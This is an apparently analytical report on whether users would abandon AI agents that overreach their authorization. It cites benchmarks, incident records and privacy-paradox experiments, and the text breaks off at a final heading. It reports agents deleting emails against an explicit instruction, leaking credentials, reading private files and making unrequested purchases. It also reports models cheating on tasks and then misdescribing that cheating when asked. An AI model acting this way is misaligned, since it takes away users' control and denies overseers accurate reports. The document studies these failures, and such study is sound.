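# Will users punish AI agents that overreach if the agents are useful enough?

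## What would it mean for users to punish an overreaching agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf with tools such as email, files, browsers or payments. It runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but it plans and takes a series of steps instead of only replying with text. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of a chatbot that drafts a travel itinerary and an agent that can search the booking sites, compare prices and buy the tickets with a stored card. An agent doing this kind of job may need logins, financial records, message histories and sometimes live control of a computer. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have put agents into browsers and apps.

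Agents sometimes use that access for things their users never authorized. Sellers of most products have a reason not to annoy their customers, because annoyed customers buy elsewhere. It is unclear whether that reason is strong enough to keep AI agents within bounds, since an agent that oversteps may also save its user hours of work every week.

### How users authorize agents

A user gives an agent both access and permission. Access is the technical means to act, such as a mailbox password or a card number. Permission covers what the user wants done with that access, and is usually narrower. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) that being able to delete the files in a folder does not give an agent permission to delete them.

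Older software had a list, set in advance, of the operations each type of user could perform. An agent gets most of its permission from ordinary sentences, which leave a lot out. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe this as a shift to the human specifying ends and the system choosing means. In their example, a user asks an agent to "book me a flight home that gets in before my daughter's recital" and to move a dentist appointment if the times conflict. The user doesn't set a price limit or say whether the agent may search old messages to find out when the recital is, so the agent has to infer both.

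Most products add some form of checking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes three designs. Before each action runs, the user can allow or deny it through a permission prompt. A model can review the actions instead and refer only the doubtful ones to the user. Or the user can write standing rules, such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting". Genasci Smith and colleagues note that how much an agent does unsupervised is a design choice, and the user doesn't always make it.

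### Overreach, error and attack

An agent overreaches when it takes an action or accesses data beyond what its user authorized, whether or not this causes visible harm. Restraint is an agent's tendency to stay within what its user authorized, or to ask before going further.

In February 2026, an open-source agent named OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails without authorization from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before it worked on her larger, real one. Yue could not stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents,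 classes the event as a malfunction. It may well have been one, but the deletions were still overreach, because the definition depends on the limit Yue set and not on why the agent crossed it.

Unauthorized data access is less conspicuous. In a simulated day that Yan wrote for an experiment, an agent helping with an airport trip reads the user's recent bank transactions to help with the budget. The agent moves no money, and the trip might even be cheaper as a result, but the user never authorized it to look through the bank account.

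Harm is a separate matter. Zhang and colleagues open with an imagined user, Emily, who wants suggestions from her agent. The agent instead deletes a handful of promotional emails on its own, as Yue's did on a larger scale. Emily loses nothing of value, but they argue that the agent has still done damage by weakening her trust and sense of control. That is a claim about how users react, and it needs its own evidence, because many people in Emily's place might not mind.

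To score overreach, Zhang and colleagues write an "authorization contract" for each task, which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the job, and a list of actions that would go beyond it. They grade each run separately for completion and overreach, so an agent can finish the job and overstep in the same run. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test for programming agents. An action counts as overreach if the user did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something on the system or reads from a place the testers had marked as sensitive. Reading a harmless file without authorization is therefore overreach under the broader definition but not under this test.

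An agent that books the right flight for the wrong date has made an error but has not overreached, because the user authorized the task. Qu and colleagues describe a contrasting case, in which a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent removes the junk files, as it should, but also removes an old file that held the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Because the folder was tidied, a user who checks only whether the job got done will count that run as a good one.

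An attack involves an outsider. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Zhang and colleagues count the resulting actions as out of authorization too, so the two categories overlap. The distinction still matters for punishment because after an attack the user can be angry with someone other than the provider.

Even without an attacker, it can be unclear whether an agent has overreached. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human grader called this overreach, but the AI model that graded the same run did not. Users will disagree over such cases too, which gives a provider a ready defence.

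### What users can do about it

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two responses to a product that gets worse. Customers can leave (exit), or they can stay and complain (voice) in an attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs".

With an agent, full exit means cancelling it and moving to a rival, or going back to doing the work by hand. A user can also partly exit by dropping to a cheaper plan, disconnecting the bank account, or keeping the agent for drafting emails but no longer letting it book travel. Voice ranges from a support ticket to a public post to a complaint to a regulator. Yue's post about the inbox was an example of voice, and it drew attention. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue was the most talked about person at Meta for one day in February.

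These responses hurt providers to different degrees, depending partly on how the provider charges. If it charges a flat monthly fee, a user who withdraws the agent's bank access but keeps paying costs the provider nothing that month, and may even save it some computing. If it charges by use or takes a cut of purchases, the same decision reduces its revenue immediately.

Hirschman was unsure how exit and voice interact. Customers who cannot easily leave have more reason to complain, but their complaints carry less weight because they cannot credibly threaten to leave. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested this on US airlines. They collected several million tweets to or about seven major carriers between August 2012 and July 2014 and matched them to flight records. When an airline's punctuality in a city got worse, more people from that city tweeted at it,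 and the effect was stronger where the airline dominated the airport. In a sample of public replies, airlines answered over a fifth of the tweets. They were more likely to answer people from markets they dominated and people who mentioned the frequent flier programme.

So customers can still complain when it is hard to leave. This applies only partly to agents. Replying to a complaint on Twitter doesn't improve an airline's service, and Gans and colleagues could not observe what else the airlines did in response. More important, passengers always know when their plane is late, while users may not know when an agent has overreached.

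### Six conditions for market discipline

For exit to discipline a provider, six things have to be true, in this order:

1. The user notices. Emily found out because she checked her mailbox. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test runs, an agent with the job of finding a quarterly target figure searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file. A user who saw only the agent's final message might never learn of it.

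2. The user minds. One of the unrequested actions in Yan's simulated day is a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. It goes beyond the task, and many people would be glad of it.

3. The user blames the provider. Cheong and colleagues list the parties who jointly shape what an agent does: the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the application, the makers of its tools, and the user who wrote the prompt. Users may also blame themselves. Yue's post began "Nothing humbles you like", and Fortune wrote of Yue as someone who had been caught out.

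4. The user has a better alternative. The rival has to be more restrained as well as capable, and the user has to be able to tell. Zhang and colleagues found overreach in all 24 configurations they tested, in about a fifth of runs overall, so a switch may only exchange one overstepping agent for another. Disclosure helps, Genasci Smith and colleagues argue, only when consumers have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go.

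5. The user can afford to move. A switching cost is the money, time, data and learned habits a user loses by moving to another provider. The UK Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), warns that people may find it hard to take their data, their preferences or an agent's "memory" of them to a competitor.

6. The provider feels the loss. Departures have to cost it more than the agent's boldness earns, and it has to connect them with overreach rather than with price or a rival's new model. OpenClaw is open-source, so its makers may not lose a subscription when somebody drops it.

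Overreach leads someone to leave only if the first five conditions all hold, which can be unlikely even when each one is likely. If each holds in 70% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, only about 17% of overreach leads anyone to leave (0.7^5). The 70% is an invented figure, and the real rates surely differ between conditions.

A user who notices an overreach and minds it can withdraw a permission without deciding whose fault it was. A user who also blames the provider can complain even without a rival agent to switch to. Because these milder responses require less than leaving does, they should, on these grounds alone, be more common.

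### A rule for staying or leaving

People want agents for what they get done. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe this as derived demand, in which users trade the quality of a decision against the effort they save. Overreach enters the same trade as a cost. A user stays with agent A if its value, minus the loss the user expects from its overreach, is at least agent B's value, minus the loss the user expects from B's overreach, minus the monthly share of the switching cost:

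V(A) − p(A) × L(A) ≥ V(B) − p(B) × L(B) − S / T

V is what the agent is worth to the user per month, p is the user's perceived chance per month of a costly overreach, and L is the resulting loss. S is the one-off cost of moving, and T is the number of months over which the user spreads it.

Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Agent A is worth $200 a month before losses and has a 2% monthly chance of causing a $1,000 loss, so it nets $180. Agent B is worth $190 with a 0.5% chance of the same loss, so it nets $185. Switching to B costs $60, or $5 a month over a year, which lowers B's net to $180 and leaves the user indifferent. B's restraint saves $15 a month in expected losses and switching offsets $5 of that, so a fully informed user stays with A as long as A is worth at least $10 a month more than B before losses.

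Suppose the user perceives only half of each risk. A then appears to net $190 and B $182.50, so the user stays with A. A user who sees the risks in full would also stay if A improved until it was worth $230, because A would then net $210 against B's $180. The two users behave the same way, but publishing overreach rates might lead the first to switch and would not change the second's choice.

The rule does not count money already lost, so an incident matters only if it changes what the user expects in the future. The user who perceived half the risk, and so put A's at 1%, will switch to B if a bad experience raises that estimate above 1.75% while the estimate for B stays the same. If the same experience persuades the user that all agents behave this way, both estimates rise together and the user has no reason to switch.

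Restricting A can be better for the user than leaving it with full access or switching to B. Suppose that cutting off A's access to payments lowers its value from $200 to $188 and its risk from 2% to 0.5%. A would then net $183, more than either alternative.

Two of the rule's terms are hard to estimate. The first is B's value, which may be lower because an agent that stops to ask takes up the user's attention. Shahidi and colleagues treat the choice of when to act and when to defer as a central problem in designing agents. The second is the loss, L, which need not be financial. Emily lost nothing she could put a price on, so if L counted only money, it would be zero and the rule would predict that she stays.

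She might leave anyway out of resentment, even if it means accepting a worse deal. That is punishment in the strict sense, and the rule can count her resentment as another monthly cost of A. A user who would pay $20 a month to be rid of a provider whose agent ignored an instruction leaves in the first example, even if she perceives half the risk. With the $230 agent, that $20 is $10 too little to make her leave.

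## How often do agents overreach, and can a buyer find out?

The rule for staying or leaving depends on p, the user's estimate of the chance of a harmful overreach. Users can base that estimate on published measurements or their own experience. Researchers have measured how often agents overstep in simulated tasks, and others have collected several thousand public reports of agents misbehaving in real use. A buyer would want to know how often a particular agent will overstep in the buyer's own work, but can't learn this from either kind of evidence.

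### One run in five

The authorization benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the widest range of everyday work. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, drawn from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They rebuilt each case as a task in a sandbox of mock services, then made 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent found the right fix but along the way posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account.

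They ran the 286 tasks with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at a low and a high setting for how much it reasons before acting. They tested each model in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. In 1,315 runs (19.2%), the agent took at least one of the unauthorized actions listed for the task. Rates by configuration ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at the high reasoning setting in OpenAI's framework.

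An agent's success at completing tasks tells a user very little about how often it oversteps. Across the 24 configurations, the completion rate and the overreach rate were uncorrelated. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task and in 19.7% of the runs in which they failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each finished about 95% of their tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 15.4% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 23.7%.

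More reasoning did not help much either. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes are statistically significant when the frameworks are pooled, but none of the 12 comparisons within a single framework is. Raising the effort setting is therefore not a dependable way to reduce overreach.

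Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. Asking probably does prevent overreach sometimes, but in 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked the user anything, it first asked after it had already taken an unauthorized action.

### The same model in different products

Qu and colleagues tested four coding products with six models between them, in 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. They planted traps in each scenario, such as a file that a careless cleanup would destroy, and a rule-based program then checked the logs and files for triggered traps. They kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. The average overreach rate was 10.8%, but the average matters less than the spread. Three of the models ran in all four products:

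| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues say OpenHands's rates are low because it tends to stop and ask whether to continue. They ran the tests with permission gates switched off, so a programmer who reviews each command in Claude Code would face less risk than the measured rate of 27.7% suggests.

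The user's wording also affected how often agents overreached, though it is unclear how much. In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that spelled out what the user consented to raised Sonnet 4.6's overreach rate from 3.9% to 15.8% and GLM 4.6's from zero to 17.1%. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, GLM 4.6's rate rose by only 2.6 percentage points.

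The reported rates are probably somewhat too high. A human reviewer rechecked 50 runs and agreed with about three-quarters of the program's findings of overreach. The false alarms all came from one type of scenario, and the reviewer found no overreach that the program had missed.

A second coding benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), reports overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. On one task, where they were asked only to migrate a database, all four of the agents shown leaked the credentials of a live system. *SNARE* generates scenarios specifically to elicit overreach, so I'd put no weight on how close its figure is to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2%.

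### Why these are not field rates

For ordinary use, Zhang and colleagues' data do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. Every task is derived from a known failure and contains some pressure to overstep, and in 118 of the 286 tasks that pressure is malicious material planted by an outsider. The unauthorized action is also technically possible in the sandbox, whereas a real employer or bank might have blocked it.

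If one ordinary task in twenty contained a comparable pressure, and agents never overstepped otherwise, they would overreach on about 1% of ordinary tasks, or roughly once every ten days for someone who delegates ten tasks a day. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and a real one would require sampling the tasks people actually delegate.

Other features of the benchmark lower the estimate. The graders looked only for the actions on each task's list, so they would have missed any overreach that the list didn't anticipate. Runs were limited to 35 turns and five minutes, which leaves out agents that work unattended for days. A single run can also miss an agent's overreach. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the sets of three.

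### Incidents on the public record

Records of real incidents avoid the artificial tasks, but they can't show how often agents overreach because they don't include the total number of tasks agents performed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,754 records from two public incident repositories. Searching these for agent products and screening the candidates against the linked news reports left 695 incidents, which the study sorted into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. The most common, found in 261 incidents (38%), was "boundary violation", in which the agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated.

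Many of these would not count as agent overreach as the term is used here, because the study's definition of an agent includes chatbots and image tools. In one boundary violation, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. In 91 of the 261, the system had high autonomy. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

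Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests they missed about 230 in all. Unreported incidents are a bigger gap, so Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as prevalence. The 38% is a share of publicized failures and does not measure how many delegated tasks go wrong.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeager behaviour and rated the harm in 79% of all the reports as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and most people who post on these sites are not typical customers. Still, some users evidently complain even when they have lost little or nothing. Only 6.6% of the reports involve unauthorized access,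 which could mean that agents seldom gain it or that users seldom notice when they do.

### Is restraint a credence good?

Economists sort a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a shirt's colour before paying for it, and a restaurant's cooking after eating there. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third kind, credence qualities, which normal use does not reveal and which the buyer can check only at extra cost. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so cannot tell whether the operation was necessary. A dishonest seller of goods with such qualities, called credence goods, can cheat customers and still leave them satisfied.

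Users can discover some overreach. The journalist got a charge on his card and a delivery of eggs. A user can also discover that emails are missing, at least if they look for one of them.

Unauthorized reading and sharing can be hard for users to detect. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon's Alexa recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee. The couple found out only because the employee told them. In the authorization benchmark, 36.6% of the overreach occurred in tasks where the unauthorized action did no direct harm, so no loss would have alerted the user.

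An agent differs from a surgeon in that software can log everything it does, so a determined user could check whether it showed restraint. But checking takes considerable work. Qu and colleagues needed two separate recording systems, because a log of shell commands omits the files an agent reads or edits with its built-in tools. Even with a complete log, the user must judge whether an agent that opened a private finance file while looking for a sales figure needed to do so. A user who doesn't know how the files are organized is in much the same position as a driver whose mechanic says the brakes had to be replaced.

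An agent's answer may be unreliable when a user asks whether it overreached. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises and caught all of them using forbidden shortcuts. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

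Users learn slowly from rare overreach, even when they can see it. The two invented agents from the rule for staying or leaving have a 2% and a 0.5% monthly chance of a costly overreach. About 78% of the first agent's users and 94% of the second's would get through a year without one. Most users therefore couldn't tell from a year's experience that the first agent is four times as risky.

When an agent accesses data quietly, its restraint is a credence good, meaning that users can't verify it even after using the agent. When its actions are conspicuous, users learn about its restraint by accident and usually late. A buyer who wants to compare agents before an accident therefore has to rely on someone else's measurements.

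### What a buyer can consult

Developers give their own account in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks and on AI self-improvement. It also has a page headed "Blocker Deception", a title that would mean nothing to most people choosing an assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the card for specialist readers and tried to skip the many parts that "look exactly the way you would expect", but a shopper wouldn't know which parts to skip.

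Most public data on model safety come from developers' own evaluations, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to provide an independent alternative. The tracker publishes results from 17 benchmarks and keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

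One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

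That deletion is both overreach and cheating, but an agent can do one without the other. If it fakes a result inside its own workspace, it has cheated its user but may not have touched anything off limits. An agent that reads a user's bank transactions to plan a better trip has overreached, even though it did the job honestly. A low cheating rate is therefore some evidence of restraint, but the tracker is not a ranking of overreach.

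### Do the rankings agree?

The rankings in Gray Swan's cheating test and the authorization benchmark partly match. OpenAI's models do best in both. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest cheating rate of Gray Swan's 20 models, far above the rates of the open models from Z.ai, the company that makes GLM. But in the authorization benchmark it overstepped in just under 20% of runs, less often than Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Models also differ much more in Gray Swan's test, where the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, than in the authorization benchmark, where the worst overstepped about one and a half times as often as the best.

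AISI's hacking exercises put OpenAI and Anthropic in the opposite order from Gray Swan's test. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI tests, the three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models finished ahead of every Anthropic model. The two orderings may both be right, because Gray Swan used different tasks and mostly newer models. AISI's definition is arguably closer to overreach, since it counts any run in which a model leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule.

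Rankings of products also vary between studies. OpenHands was far more restrained than its rivals in Qu and colleagues' study, but in the authorization benchmark it averaged 18.1%, close to the other two frameworks' 19.6% and 19.7%. The order of the models can reverse within a single study. Of the three models in the table above, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overreach rate in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. A buyer who picked a product from a ranking of models alone could choose badly.

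The testers attach caveats to their figures that a league table leaves out. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, says its counts of cheating are what its current tool detected, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". I would take a gap as wide as Gray Swan's seriously but ignore a difference of two or three points.

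Few ordinary buyers probably see any of this. InternetUA describes the tracker as a tool for AI developers and for companies choosing a model to deploy. Technology sites covered the launch within days, and Cawley (2026) covered it for TechRadar's professional readers on 6 December in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Press coverage is weak evidence that customers know about the results, and weaker evidence that they would use them to choose an agent. A large company can at least run its own trials and pay someone to read the logs.

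Readers who do look will often find that the ranking covers older models. Gray Swan's list of recent releases has five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The authorization benchmark, the most direct test of overreach in everyday tasks, came out in October with results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by mid-November OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2.

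## Do people act on the privacy concerns they state?

Even with an accurate and current ranking, a buyer would have to mind overreach enough to act on it. Asking people whether they mind is not enough, because people often say they care about something and then do nothing. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for privacy, where the "privacy paradox" is the reported gap between how much people say they care about privacy and what they do to protect it. If people treat overreach by agents the same way, a provider could worry the public and still lose hardly any customers.

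Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their choices imply they want. In experiments, people's choices about privacy change a great deal with small changes in how the options are presented, which makes it hard to trust the choices and dismiss the statements.

### The first measurements

Early experiments grouped people by their stated concern about privacy, then observed them shopping in a simulated online store. The more and less concerned groups disclosed the same amount, according to Cofone's review, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026). In one of the experiments, from 2001, the questions included how photogenic and how conceited the shoppers thought they were.

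In 2007, Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked people which personal details they would be willing to disclose, then compared the answers with what the same people later disclosed on request. People disclosed more than they had said they would. Spyros Kokolakis's review, *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), traces the term "privacy paradox" to their 2007 paper and to one from 2001. Norberg and Horne's companion paper, *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior* (2007), discusses people who dislike providing a piece of information and then provide it "for no apparent benefit".

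Other researchers have tried to measure how much money people think their privacy is worth, and the amounts were low. One study in Kokolakis's review found that internet users valued their browsing history at about 7 euros.

### What a small reward changes

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, suspected that the prices people put on their privacy depend on how researchers ask for them. Over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, their assistants offered women entering two clothing stores a gift card for taking a short survey. The survey was a decoy, and the experiment began when each shopper came out to collect her card, which could be an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card that linked her purchases to her name.

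Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and could swap it for the $12 card. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Two more groups started with no card and chose between the two, and the researchers varied which card was described first. All four groups had the same two options, so if shoppers had a fixed price for their privacy, about the same share of each group should have left with the anonymous card.

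| How the shopper met the choice | Took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Started with the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

In a fifth group, the anonymous card was also worth more, and 95.7% took it, so the shoppers evidently understood the offer. Effort explains little of the gap, since swapping only meant dropping one card into a bin and taking another from the bin beside it. The fivefold difference between 52% and 10% is more important than either figure. The 349 participants were all women at one mall, and the data went to researchers, not advertisers, so neither percentage is a general measure of how many people value privacy at $2.

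*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the result to reference dependence, the tendency to judge an outcome against a starting point and to weigh losses more than equal gains. Shoppers in the mall who started with anonymity would lose it by swapping, while those who started without it had to buy it, and about one in ten did. A user whose agent is connected to their whole mailbox by default is in the second group's position, and has to spend time or give up some features to get privacy back.

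In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment, first reported in 2017, that they ran during the rollout of a digital wallet to thousands of MIT students. They asked students to share their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza for doing so. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Students also chose a wallet from a randomly ordered list, and the order affected which one they adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made them more willing to give up data.

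The pizza experiment offered students pizza in exchange for their friends' data, so it measures how much they protected their friends as much as how much they valued privacy. Agents raise the same issue, because a user who connects a mailbox also shares everything other people have sent to it.

### General attitudes and particular choices

The legal scholar Daniel Solove denies that there is a paradox. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), as Cofone summarizes it, Solove argues that researchers have confused general attitudes with decisions made in a specific context. Someone can support strict food safety laws and still eat at a street stall. Similarly, someone can think companies collect too much data and also think one supermarket's loyalty card will do no harm. Their decision to use the card shows how they judged one risk, but it is weak evidence of how much they value privacy.

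This objection works well against the early shopping experiments, which compared people's general concern about privacy with their answers to one store's questions. It works less well against Norberg and colleagues, who compared people's intentions and behaviour for the same personal details. It also does not explain the gift card results, where everyone faced the same decision and only the starting point differed.

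People's general privacy attitudes are also a weak guide to how they answer specific questions about AI. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) collected the responses of 1,000 real users from five studies of chatbots and agents. It gave language models each user's demographics, experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes, then had the models predict how that user had answered questions about sharing data. Attitudes were often not the most useful of the three, and the best model was right only 40.4% of the time, though the models' own limitations may explain some of the errors. The answers were mostly survey responses too, so what people say about privacy in general can differ from what they say about specific cases even when no real data is at stake.

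A provider therefore can't use a poll in which most people say they worry about AI agents to estimate how many would cancel an agent that had read their bank transactions.

### Why worried people still share

Each of the usual explanations for the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behavior affects a different part of the decision to stay or leave. An indifferent user sees almost no loss in overreach, while an ignorant one underestimates how likely it is. A user with present bias gives too much weight to today's convenience and too little to a loss that may come next year. A resigned user assumes that every rival is just as bad. A user making a rational trade-off knows the risk but finds the service worth it. A visibly more restrained rival might win over the resigned user but probably not the indifferent one.

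Some people probably are indifferent. Cofone describes an experiment in which buyers showed no preference between two online stores when prices were equal, even though one store asked for more sensitive information. These buyers may not have cared about the difference, or they may not have noticed it. Acquisti and colleagues cite a study in which participants paid moderately more at stores with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made the privacy information prominent. Also, half the women who started with an anonymous card turned down $2 to give it up, which indifference can't explain.

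People therefore act against their stated privacy concerns partly because they lack information, but giving them more does not always help. In the MIT experiment, telling students more about the privacy trade-offs did not make them more likely to follow their stated preferences. A label that compares two stores at the moment of purchase may work better than an explanation of trade-offs, because it gives the buyer a way to act on the concern.

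Cofone tested present bias by offering 357 people a choice of Starbucks vouchers. They could take $7 and let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or take $5 and stay off it. They could decide at once or wait a week for more details about the website. People who expect to give in to temptation should be willing to pay to lock in the private option early, and people who are unsure of the risk should be willing to pay to wait. In one group, waiting cost $1 of the voucher's value, and 17 of 118 people (14.4%) paid to wait. In another, deciding at once cost $1, and 12 of 120 people (10%) paid to lock in privacy. In that group 61% waited, compared with 22% who waited when neither option carried a charge.

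Cofone concludes that uncertainty about future harm, rather than temptation, drives most of these decisions, but the data are too weak to show this. The difference between 17 and 12 people could easily be chance, and people who just wanted an extra dollar would also have waited when waiting paid more. The design would also miss people who are prone to temptation but do not know it, because they would not pay to bind themselves. The experiment is still evidence against general indifference to privacy. With no charge on either option, 30 of 119 people immediately gave up $2 to keep their name and favourite drink off a website.

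Nora Draper and Joseph Turow proposed in 2019 that people feel "digital resignation", meaning that they want to control their data but have concluded that they can't. In a 2019 Pew survey that Cofone cites, 81% of respondents thought the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits, which suggests that the public isn't content with the exchange. Acquisti and colleagues suggest how resignation could reinforce itself. People who feel they have little privacy put a lower price on it, accept offers for their data more readily, and then have even less privacy. Resigned users do nothing, just as indifferent users do, but they should act if someone offers them an effective way to refuse.

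Evidence from China supports the view that people rationally trade privacy for useful services. Long Chen, Yadong Huang, Shumiao Ouyang and Wei Xiong, in *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand* (2021), combined a survey of users of the payment app Alipay with records of how often they had authorized data sharing with third-party "mini-programs" in the app. Users who said they were more concerned about privacy authorized sharing about as often as everyone else. They also tended to benefit more from the mini-programs, which offset their greater concern. Chen and colleagues suggest that people develop privacy concerns partly through using digital services.

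If that holds for agents, the most worried users may be among the least likely to leave, because they have connected the most accounts and get the most done. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a later study of agents, is compatible with this. It found that people who knew AI better and used it more were more willing to let an agent share their data.

People seem to weigh usefulness against privacy, but loosely enough that the default often determines what they choose. A trade-off between fixed values can't fully explain their choices, which also depend on the card a shopper starts with and the order of wallets on a list, even though neither changes the risks or the benefits.

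### When refusal takes one tap

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Agreeing and refusing each take one tap, and apps may not withhold features from people who refuse. The analytics company Flurry estimated in the first weeks that about 4% of US users had allowed tracking. Other companies, which counted differently, reported several times that share but still found that most people refused.

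iPhones had already had a setting that limited ad tracking. Users had to find it for themselves, and only a minority turned it on. The prompt did not need to persuade anyone that tracking was bad. It took away the effort of refusing, and it took away the default that had counted silence as consent. Android users reacted in a similar way in a market experiment cited by Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*: they withdrew consent much more often when apps asked for specific data during use than when apps asked for broad permission at installation.

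Refusal rates under Apple's prompt are good evidence against indifference and fit resignation well. They are weaker evidence that people would give anything up for privacy. Someone who refuses tracking loses nothing noticeable, except perhaps some better-targeted advertisements, whereas someone who cuts off an agent's access to email can no longer use it to answer email. The refusal rates are probably close to the most that privacy concern can produce when acting on it requires almost no sacrifice.

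### What users of AI assistants say they would pay

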